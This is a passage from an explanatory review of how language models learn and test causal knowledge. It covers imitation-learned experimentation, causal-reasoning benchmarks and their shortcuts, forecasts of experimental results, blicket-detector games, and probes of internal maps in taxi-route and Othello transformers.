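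A language model can mistake a feature of the text for a feature of the world. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on artificial texts that described how events were related in time or space, or what would have happened otherwise, to test whether the models would infer causes that no text had stated. The models tended to infer that whichever event the text mentioned first was the cause. When the researchers randomised the order of mention, the models still inferred that earlier events caused later ones. They could correctly deduce from relations in time and space that one event did not cause another, but had difficulty inferring causes from counterfactual statements, which are much better evidence of causation.

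*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) attributes a related problem to the training method. Arpit argues that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained by ordinary next-word prediction doesn't learn to rely only on the earlier words that are causally relevant, even if the words appear in causal order. In his artificial setting, neither more data nor a larger model removes this limit, but a modified training method does much better on data unlike the training set. He also reports gains on question answering in ordinary language, though only as a proof of concept. If Arpit is right, a model can read many correct causal statements and still apply them badly in unfamiliar cases.

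### Learning to experiment by imitation

A planner that knows neither the facts nor the mechanism can still do well if it knows how to discover them. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system can learn this skill passively, as an aspiring scientist might learn to run new experiments by reading about past ones.

Their formal argument concerns a system of n variables connected by a causal graph. The training data show an expert dealing with many such systems, each with a different graph. The expert always does the same two things:

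do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best actions for the current goal

The opening series of interventions is fixed, so an imitator can memorize it and repeat it on a new system. This gives the imitator all the information about that system that the expert would have had. It doesn't need to know the new graph beforehand, because its interventions reveal the graph. (If variables interact, the expert has to intervene on combinations of them.) Choosing the best action is a calculation from this information, and nothing in principle prevents an imitator from learning that calculation from examples. The imitator also avoids the self-delusion of the prize-or-frog game, because this expert has no private knowledge and discovers everything it needs during the recording.

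A network might still fail to carry over either step to a new system, so Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, new effect strengths and a new amount of noise. The agent could run five experiments, each setting one variable to 4 or −4, and then had to make a named variable as large as possible. They trained a network purely to imitate an expert, on graphs in which D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through common causes. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest one. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could affect E in the way that A did.

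The agent earned close to the best possible reward on the test graphs. To see whether it was using a shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with four simpler rules:

- Repeat the intervention that gave the target its highest value.
- Repeat the intervention that changed the target most, with the sign reversed if the target fell.
- Choose the variable most strongly associated with the target, taking each variable separately.
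- Do the same while controlling for the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these rules.

An invented case shows how the rules can fail. Suppose there is no noise and E equals 2 × D + 0.9 × B, except that negative results shrink to a fifth of their size, as they do in this environment. The agent tries D = −4 while B is zero, and E falls to −1.6. It tries B = 4 while D is zero, and E rises to 3.6. Both rules based on the experiments would choose B = 4. An agent that understands the shrinkage will set D to 4, which it has never tried, and E will rise to 8.

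Experimenting at test time was essential. The agent did much worse when the researchers removed the experimental phase from training and testing, or let it only watch the variables in that phase, although watching was better than having no experimental phase. The variety of the training data mattered too. The original data covered 1,277 graph structures, and the agent generalised less well with 428 and poorly with 195. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that diverse training data are important for small transformers to answer counterfactual questions from examples in their input.

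Another version had ten variables. Only five were relevant in any episode, and a cue marked which ones. The expert intervened only on those five. The agent learned to do the same for sets of five that had never appeared together in training, testing each relevant variable once and leaving the others alone. It then used the results to reach its goal. Unlike a scientist, though, it didn't have to judge which variables might matter.

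### The odd one out

The next task was harder because the agent saw only an image of a room containing objects of different colours, shapes and textures. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. In the first three trials it had a magic wand that could change an object, so it could, for example, make one object the only square, pick it up and see whether it got a reward. In the final trial it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature.

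Agents trained to imitate an expert learned to do this, and could do it with new combinations of features. They also handled a harder arrangement, in which changing one object makes a different object unique. In training, this arrangement had applied to at most two features at once, but the agents still succeeded when it applied to all three. During training they also had to predict written explanations, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that a particular object was the only square one. Without the explanations, they learned and generalised much less well.

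The explanations had an even larger effect when the experience itself was uninformative. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had to predict explanations about shape during training chose the uniquely shaped object, and agents whose explanations mentioned another feature chose by that feature. The agents did no experiments, but the result bears directly on Pearl's argument because the explanations supplied information that the data lacked. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could be the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl had asked for. However, the agents depended on the explanations being correct, since a false one would have fitted the training rewards just as well.

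### A language model with four examples

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. In the prompt's four example games, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, but in the test game it was the third. The model chose which object to change and how, read whether this earned a reward, and then picked one of three objects.

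The model could extend the strategy to the third, unfamiliar feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Without either, it had some success with the two familiar features. An explanation might be that the rewarded feature could not be colour, and the model wrote its own explanations in the test game. Either kind of help raised the average score, and both together gave the most reliable results. With help, the model did far better than chance even when the last trial contained an unexpected fourth object.

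The model's performance depended on the examples it was given. In the main examples, the expert always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the expert stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, the model did drastically worse on games where texture counted. Those examples never showed anyone testing texture or failing more than once. The researchers had also chosen the best of ten candidate prompts, using games with the familiar features. So the experiment shows that a model trained only on text can extend a strategy for experimenting to a new case when given good examples, but not that it would experiment without them.

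Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The agents' training data contained an expert's interventions, the causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the possible experiments were few and fixed in advance. The researchers expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training. Confounding remains a problem for a passive learner that can never intervene.

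### What writers report

A language model that can't experiment has to rely on what people chose to write. Suppose a home remedy cures 20% of the people who try it. Of those it cures, 40% write about it online, compared with 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 people, 80 report a cure and 40 report a failure, so two-thirds of the accounts are favourable. A model that predicts these accounts perfectly has learned

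P(cured | do(remedy), someone wrote about it) = 80/120 ≈ 67%

The data are misleading even though the people really did take the remedy. If cured people are eight times as likely to write about a remedy as people it didn't cure, one that cures 10% will appear to cure 47%. The accounts will still rank remedies correctly if that ratio is the same for every remedy. But they will exaggerate the benefit of taking any remedy over doing nothing if people rarely write about getting better on their own.

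Writers also turn correlations into causal claims. A journalist who saw only the hospital's totals might report that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 21 percentage points. That claim is about an intervention, but the evidence is observational. If a hundred websites repeat it, a model trained to predict text will learn to give it a higher probability, although the repetition adds no evidence that it is true. Experts have trouble with this too, and Lampinen and colleagues mention the long medical dispute about confounding in studies of alcohol and the heart. Other writers criticise such claims or report randomised trials, so a model might learn which kinds of report tend to be reliable.

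### When correlations and experiments disagree

A model that has both kinds of evidence won't necessarily follow the right one. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers on records from artificial worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. The model receives four records from a world and has to predict Y when someone sets X to each of several values.

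When all four records were observations, increasing the share of interventional examples in training from none to all made the model's predictions steeper in the wrong direction. This is less surprising than Xun suggests, because four observations can't determine the direction and Xun had picked test worlds where the correlation misleads. The more informative comparison is between models that were all trained only on interventional questions but received different kinds of records.

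| Records the model receives | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Even a perfect method would get the direction wrong in four or five of the 50 worlds, because the records are noisy. The model with mixed records did much worse, although half of its records came from the relevant experiment. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations didn't solve the problem. When Xun deleted the observations, the same model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use experiments but tended to follow a correlation when the records contained one. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still chose the wrong direction in about 32% of worlds with mixed records, compared with 6% for a version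 that received only interventions.

These networks take rows of numbers as input rather than prose, and they are much smaller than current language models, so the result may not apply to a language model weighing a clinical trial against a newspaper story. It does show that adding reports of experiments to the training data may not be enough.

### What nobody writes down

People rarely write what their readers already know. A recipe says to knead the dough until it is smooth, but not how hard to push or what to do with the other hand. A model can infer some of this from indirect mentions, such as complaints about dough that stuck to the table. Other knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, goes unwritten because the people who have it can't put it into words.

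Most texts also describe the effects of people's actions, whereas a planner needs to know the effects of its own. The robot arm's 70% success rate at picking up a cup depends on its motors, its grip and the cup. A language model controlling the arm may have read thousands of descriptions of people lifting cups, but to learn this rate it will have to try the arm or read a log of someone else's attempts with it.

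## How well do language models predict and plan interventions?

Researchers mainly test language models' knowledge of interventions by setting formal problems with a calculable answer, asking for forecasts of real experiments, and letting the models run their own experiments. In each case a model can score well without being able to plan, because the answer may have been in its training data or a simpler rule may give the same answers as causal reasoning. A score therefore means little unless we also know how well the simpler rule would score.

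### Problems with a calculable answer

Two benchmarks from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, shaped the formal tests of causal reasoning. Each Corr2Cause problem states which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. CLadder, described in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), has about 10,000 questions on small causal graphs, covering all three levels of the ladder of causation. A program computes each answer from the graph and its probabilities, and templates turn the problem into ordinary language.

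In early tests, none of 17 models did satisfactorily on Corr2Cause, and some nearly always answered that there was no causation, according to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025). But after training on the benchmark's own examples, RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, reached an F1 of 95% on the original test. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the true relations and claims few false ones. Such a large jump raises the suspicion that the model learned how the questions are built.

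In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) investigated the same suspicion about CLadder. They used its program to generate 9,866 new yes-or-no questions whose exact wording was unlikely to be in the models' training data. As a baseline, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were superficial features, such as the length of the question, whether it contained the word "increase", and which of the first two probabilities was larger. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "With reasoning" means the model worked through intermediate steps before answering.

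| System | All questions | Average effect of an action | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87 | 97 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 99 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 96 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 95 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 94 | 99 | 93 |

The random forest does so well on average effects because many of these questions give the rate of an outcome without the action, then the rate with it, and ask whether doing the action would raise the rate. Comparing the two numbers gives the right answer. The same method led the hospital planner to withhold a useful treatment, but here its accuracy is nearly perfect. Some questions list as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are still nearly always enough to answer correctly.

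Changing the names in a question doesn't stop a model from using the question's form as a shortcut. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on a version of the test with nonsense words and 95% on one where the causal relations contradict common sense. It couldn't have got these scores by recalling facts about the world, but it could still have relied on the form of the questions.

The last column is better evidence of reasoning. In a deterministic counterfactual, such as Pearl's firing squad problem, chance plays no part in how causes act. The random forest did no better than a coin toss on these 960 questions, so the superficial features that Clarke and colleagues gave it can't account for a score of 94%. A more capable learner may have found a subtler pattern, but nobody has yet identified one that would explain the score.

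### Questions with the essentials removed

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the problems no longer had a unique solution. With some or all of the probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to single words. It answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but nearly always got it wrong after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

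The sensitivity to single words is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning. The results of the other deletions are weaker evidence against sound reasoning than they seem. When a question gives separate recovery rates for severe and mild cases, it is easy to guess that severity belongs in the graph. Some answers also don't depend on the numbers. If X and Y are both causes of a third variable and nothing else connects them, X has no effect on Y whatever the probabilities are, and a careful reasoner would say so without seeing them.

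Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training text. They tested whether the skill carries over to CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions about abstractly named variables. Every commercial model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79%.

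Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLadder examples, and these models then scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench. This is a reason not to take CLadder scores at face value, but it also counts against the proposed explanation. If the commercial models had picked up the same patterns from the internet, they should have beaten chance too. It is also strange that commercial models of such different ability all scored 50%. They had to answer in one word, and something about the prompt or the wording may have made them all fail in the same way. Finding out would require examining the wrong answers.

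Other tests compare models with people instead of with an answer key. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gave 11 judgement tasks about an effect with two independent causes to more than 20 models and a group of people. For example, if an alarm goes off that either a burglar or a cat could have triggered, learning that the cat was in the room makes a burglary less likely. People tend to make this adjustment too weakly, and they also tend to treat independent causes as linked. Most of the models showed neither bias, and their probability judgements fitted a small causal model well, particularly when they reasoned step by step. People also seemed to allow for causes the problem hadn't mentioned, whereas most models kept more closely to the stated rules. That helps in a formal problem, but a planner in the real world often needs to suspect a cause that nobody has mentioned.

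### Forecasting how people respond

Testing models on experiments with people avoids the problem of artificial questions, because the correct answer is what actually happened. But the published results may be in a model's training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from well-known economics literature, so recall could explain much of that score.

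In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 the material shown to participants, had it simulate the answers of many different Americans, and compared the simulated answers across conditions. Because the researchers decided which material each simulated person saw, the comparison has the form of an intervention. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which was as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cut-off, whose results the model could not have recalled.

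However, correlation ignores scale, so forecasts that are all twice too large can still correlate perfectly with the truth. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, as people also tend to, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper taz about the study's publication in *Nature* in July 2026. As with the shop's advertisements, forecasts that exaggerate every effect by the same factor can show which option is best but not whether it is worth its cost. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies that involved field experiments.

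Realistic answers aren't enough either, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. If 55% of people support a policy without seeing a message and 65% support it after seeing one, a simulation in which 60% support it either way gets the overall level of support right but misses the 10-point effect.

### Economics experiments after the cut-off

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave the most recent models a stricter test. The models received plans that economists had published before they had results, and had to forecast the size of each effect without web access. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with papers that first became public after the model's cut-off. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cut-off is the end of April 2026, this left 862 effects from 21 papers.

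Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If people's monthly earnings had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be an error of $53. But most of the effects were small, so even a forecaster who knew nothing about the experiments would often have been close. For comparison, the table includes two crude rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that always predicts the average effect in the other papers. The last column subtracts the error from the experiments' limited samples, for the questions where this was possible.

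| Forecaster, papers since May 2026 | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average of other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error is 39% lower than the better crude rule's, and 55% lower in the last column. The models can therefore predict, to some extent, which interventions have large effects.

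Leaked results are unlikely to explain this. None of the models reported recognising any of the findings, though they did recognise some in papers that Vivalt had excluded because earlier versions were public. When Vivalt removed the papers that a model had forecast best, up to half of them, the model still beat the average of the rest.

The plans may still have helped the model, because economists usually write down which result they expect, and often how large an effect their experiment could detect. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. Leaving out papers whose plans reported pilot results or hypothetical findings made little difference, but a plan can reveal what its authors expect without either. It would be useful to test a model on only a one-line description of the intervention, since a planner that generates its own interventions would have no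 expert's plan to use.

A good forecast could also come from knowing the typical effects of each kind of intervention, for example that reminders usually change behaviour a little and cash grants change spending a lot. Vivalt's crude rules don't test for this, because they give every intervention the same forecast. She cites an older collection of development studies, in which averaging earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome gave a median error of 0.093. Those were different experiments, so the comparison with Astra's 0.053 is only suggestive.

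If this explanation is right, the forecasts would still be useful for planning. The usual effect of sending a reminder is an interventional prediction, and someone deciding whether to send reminders needs to know it. But the forecasts would be less trustworthy for unfamiliar kinds of intervention, or where some local circumstance reverses the usual result, because a model that relies on typical effects should do worse in those cases. 21 papers are too few to test this well.

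The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it 65% of the time, and the other models' ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a planner could use the width of a range to decide whether to act on the forecast or run a trial.

### Forecasting laboratory results

Confidence has been much less informative in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 tasks taken from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and their accuracy was far too low to guide research. It was about 20% whether or not the models were confident, and whether or not they thought the outcome could be predicted without doing the experiment. Leaked results would have raised these scores, so they can't explain the low accuracy. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) chose a more optimistic title,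 *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, but some frontier models in *SciPredict* also surpassed human experts and were still wrong most of the time.

Economics may be easier to forecast, since most effects are small and so a moderate guess is rarely far off. *SciPredict* also predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

Machine-learning researchers usually want to know which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that combines a version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task with a program that retrieves papers. In language processing, the system chose the better idea 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin. It scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had generated. The system could not have recalled the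 results for these ideas, because none had been published.

A laboratory that can afford to test only one idea from each pair would pick the better one in about 64 cases out of 100, compared with 50 by guessing. This modest advantage is useful when experiments are expensive, but the laboratory still has to test the idea it picks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, for the same kind of shortlisting.

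### Which objects start the machine?

A planner that can't predict an action's effect may be able to discover it by experimenting. The standard test of this ability comes from research on children. It uses a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on top of it. The learner tries different objects to work out which are blickets and what rule the machine follows. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning any one blicket is enough, or conjunctive, meaning all of them must be present. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes a virtual version for testing machine learners.

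In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with adults on a version of the blicket task with four objects, two of which mattered. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that knowledge of earlier studies would help less. Each model played 24 games under each rule, and 51 adults played under each. The table counts a game as a success only if the player identified both the rule and the exact objects.

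| Player | Success, any one is enough | Success, both are needed | Tests per successful game, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 (one game) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models did worse than the best human players when both objects were needed, but they define the best players as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

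All the players did worse when both objects were needed. Samiei and colleagues explain that this rule takes longer to establish because there are more alternatives to exclude. That is true if the player starts by testing single objects. Suppose the nexioms are A and B. If either is enough, testing the four objects one at a time solves the puzzle, because only A and B switch the machine on. If both are needed, all four tests fail and the player learns little about which objects matter.

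But a player can begin with all four objects and leave out one at a time. If A and B are the nexioms and both are needed, the machine stays off when either is left out and comes on when C or D is left out. These four tests solve the puzzle, so neither rule is harder in itself, and the handicap seems to come from which tests players try first. A player can always solve the puzzle in at most eight tests by trying each object alone and then, if the machine never comes on, leaving out each one in turn. GPT-5 and the adults both averaged more than ten tests in the games they won.

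DeepSeek-reasoner and o4-mini used few tests in the games they won, and lost most of the others. They may have stopped testing too early. When they picked the wrong objects, they most often misjudged only one of the four, which would fit that explanation.

The preference for disjunctive rules also appears in other versions of the task. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved every game in the disjunctive baseline. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines a different bias, the tendency to choose tests that fit what one already believes. Suppose a player thinks that A and B are both needed, and keeps testing groups that contain both. The machine comes on every time, but it would also come on if A alone were enough. Only a test that leaves out A or B can show that the belief is wrong. The paper measures this bias by comparing how often a model tests cases that don't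 fit its current hypothesis with how often it tests cases that do.

Choosing their own tests helps people even when the evidence is the same. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the adults who did their own testing found the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched a recording of the same tests. In a small experiment from *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters needed an average of 2.95 queries to identify a cause when it could switch factors on and off, and 5.29 when it could only watch. The model got different evidence in the two conditions, so the gain may come entirely from better data.

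### Experiments on a budget

The blicket task has few possibilities and no noise. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) sets a harder problem with four to seven numerical variables. The agent first gets a table of 15 to 50 observations. It can then set one variable at a time to a chosen value and receive new measurements. It may make at most two more interventions than an ideal experimenter would need, and then it submits a causal graph.

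Deb and colleagues compared two language models with a classical algorithm that tests which variables are independent, then uses interventions to determine the arrow directions that those tests cannot. The table shows F1 scores, which count an arrow as correct only if it points in the right direction.

| Method | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 14% | 43% |
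| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 23% |
| Random graph, no data | 24% | – |

Interventions tripled the classical algorithm's score but did not improve the language models' scores. Sonnet did slightly worse with them. On two of the six difficulty levels, its score fell in a way consistent with it revising correct arrows after seeing the experimental results. Xun's small transformers also made poor use of experiments when they had observations as well.

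Sonnet's lead on observations alone overstates how well it did. Observations leave the direction of many arrows undetermined. The classical algorithm leaves those arrows undirected and loses points for each one, while Sonnet guesses. Of the arrows Sonnet submitted, 39% were right, compared with 83% for the algorithm. The graphs are also dense enough that random guessing scores 24%, and GPT-5.4 did no better than that.

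When the models could intervene, giving them tools for calculating correlations and testing independence lowered their scores to 28% for Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5.4. They ran more statistical tests, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows. The models couldn't write code in any of these tests. An agent that can program, as many now can, might run the classical algorithm itself, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it would think to do so. The algorithm is also unreliable on the hardest level, where it had seven variables and only 15 noisy observations and scored 15% even with interventions.

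Both this task and the blicket games end when the agent reports what it has found. With blickets, acting on the finding is trivial, since anyone who knows that A and B are both needed can start the machine. In a larger causal graph, the agent would also have to work out which variable to change, by how much and with what side effects. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained by imitation did have to do this, but only in a small artificial system.

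### What trial and error adds

After pretraining most current models on text, developers train them with reinforcement learning on programming, tool use and problem-solving, so the models also learn from the results of their own actions. A model's success at experimenting or planning therefore doesn't show how much it had already learned from text.

The difficulty is more serious for some tests than for others. A model can run a program repeatedly during training, but it can't hand out cash grants and survey the households a year later. Its information about the effects of cash grants must come from other people's records, even if reinforcement learning has improved how it uses them. The forecasts in Vivalt's study and in Hewitt and colleagues' study are therefore stronger evidence about passive learning than the blicket results. Developers can easily include puzzles like the blicket task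 in training, so a good score may reflect practice.

To measure what interaction adds, researchers need to compare the same model before and after interacting. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, discussed earlier, made such a comparison and found that reinforcement learning weakened the models' repetitive habits. This suggests that practice can improve how a model explores, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned more about cause and effect.

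Clarke and colleagues trained their four open models on written answers, so their study compares training on more text with training on less. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on CLadder. After training on 16,000 worked examples, they all scored above 94%, regardless of size. Since such examples can raise scores this much, and nobody outside the company knows which examples a commercial model saw, we can infer little from its high score about how it learned.

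The two DeepSeek models in the blicket study seem to offer a more direct comparison, although the reasoning version had more opportunity to think before each move. It won 8 of 24 games when both objects were needed, and the chat version won one. Extra thinking alone can make a large difference. On CLadder, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when it answered immediately and 95% when it reasoned first, without further training.

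A fair test would therefore give a pretrained model and its interactively trained successor the same instructions and the same time to reason. It would also include a third model, trained on written logs of the successor's experiments without taking any actions. If the third model did as well as the successor, the benefit would come from the data that acting produced, which a passive learner can also use. If it did worse, something about choosing the actions would matter too, as it seems to for the adults who learned less from watching the same tests.

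## Can models learned from recordings of games, journeys and video be used to plan?

A list of moves or a video shows what happened step by step, including much that nobody would bother to write down. But such recordings seldom come with an explanation, and most video doesn't record which actions people chose. A system trained on them may learn to predict very well how they continue. To be useful for planning, the system's predictions also have to stay accurate when the planner chooses actions that the people in the recordings didn't.

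### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The training data didn't include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

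All three models predicted well. The turn they ranked highest was nearly always legal, and they produced a valid route for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of the models' turns with random legal turns that still left the destination reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

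| Training routes | No detours | Detour on 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so when 1% of turns were detours, only about a third of rides would have had one. Almost a third of the rides failed, so the model seems to have rarely recovered from even a single detour.

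No confounder misled these models, because the starting point and the turns determine where the taxi is. The problem is more likely that the records don't show how to continue from intersections off a shortest route, because a driver following that route never visits them. This violates one of the conditions Kori and Russo list, that each action must sometimes occur in each state. Random walks include all sorts of wrong turns. The random-walk model also had far more data than the shortest-route model, 91 million routes against 2.9 million. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on altered street lengths had 31 million routes and coped with detours no better than the shortest-route model.

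A high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence that a model tracks the current state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test. If two routes arrive at the same intersection with the same destination, a model that has recovered the map should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 50% on this test and the other two scored 10% or less. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the true map.

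### Losing track of the taxi

That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. Almost every intersection has its own pattern of activity, which the researchers could use to tell where the taxi was. For 99.6% of intersections, they were right at least 90% of the time.

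To check that the model uses these patterns, the researchers took rides that were one turn from the destination and replaced the pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another intersection next to the same destination. The model then chose the turn that would have been correct from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection and 0% when they made no edit. They also found a separate pattern that gives the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

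The model fails when it loses track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores over 4,500 patterns in a small part of its internal space, so the patterns overlap. The signal for the current intersection gets much weaker when a ride has already lasted at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test rides used to draw the map, and repeated detours also lead to them. Another intersection's pattern can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

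When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's pattern for the taxi's true position after every turn, the share of test rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On the hardest detour test, which replaces 75% of the model's choices with the legal turn it ranks lowest, success rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of those rides failed even with this correction, so either the correction was imperfect or the model has other problems too.

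The accuracy of the internal map also depends on the training data. In the model trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and none of its rides passed the hardest detour test. A smaller model trained on random walks passed on 77.5% of rides, apparently because it lost track of its location less often. Its internal map was about as good as the large model's.

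### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on new games was still 0.02%, so the model couldn't simply have memorised games.

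They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. At its best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained model. A simpler, linear probe did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

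To test whether the model uses this internal board, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model couldn't have been matching the board to a remembered game.

Knowing which moves are legal isn't enough to win. A planner could use the model to continue many games from each possible move, work out who won, and choose the move that won most often. But the model learned from random play, so the planner would choose moves that do well against an opponent who plays at random.

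Training on expert games would give more realistic replies, but it made the model less robust. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on both models, the one trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxis, the random games were more varied, but there were also far more of them, since only about 140,000 championship games were available.

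Even models trained on random games may not retain the whole board in a form they can use for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The taxi model likewise tends to have similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. Treating positions with the same legal moves alike helps a model predict those moves, but planning to win requires telling the positions apart, since one may be winning and the other losing.

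### Predicting orbits without forces

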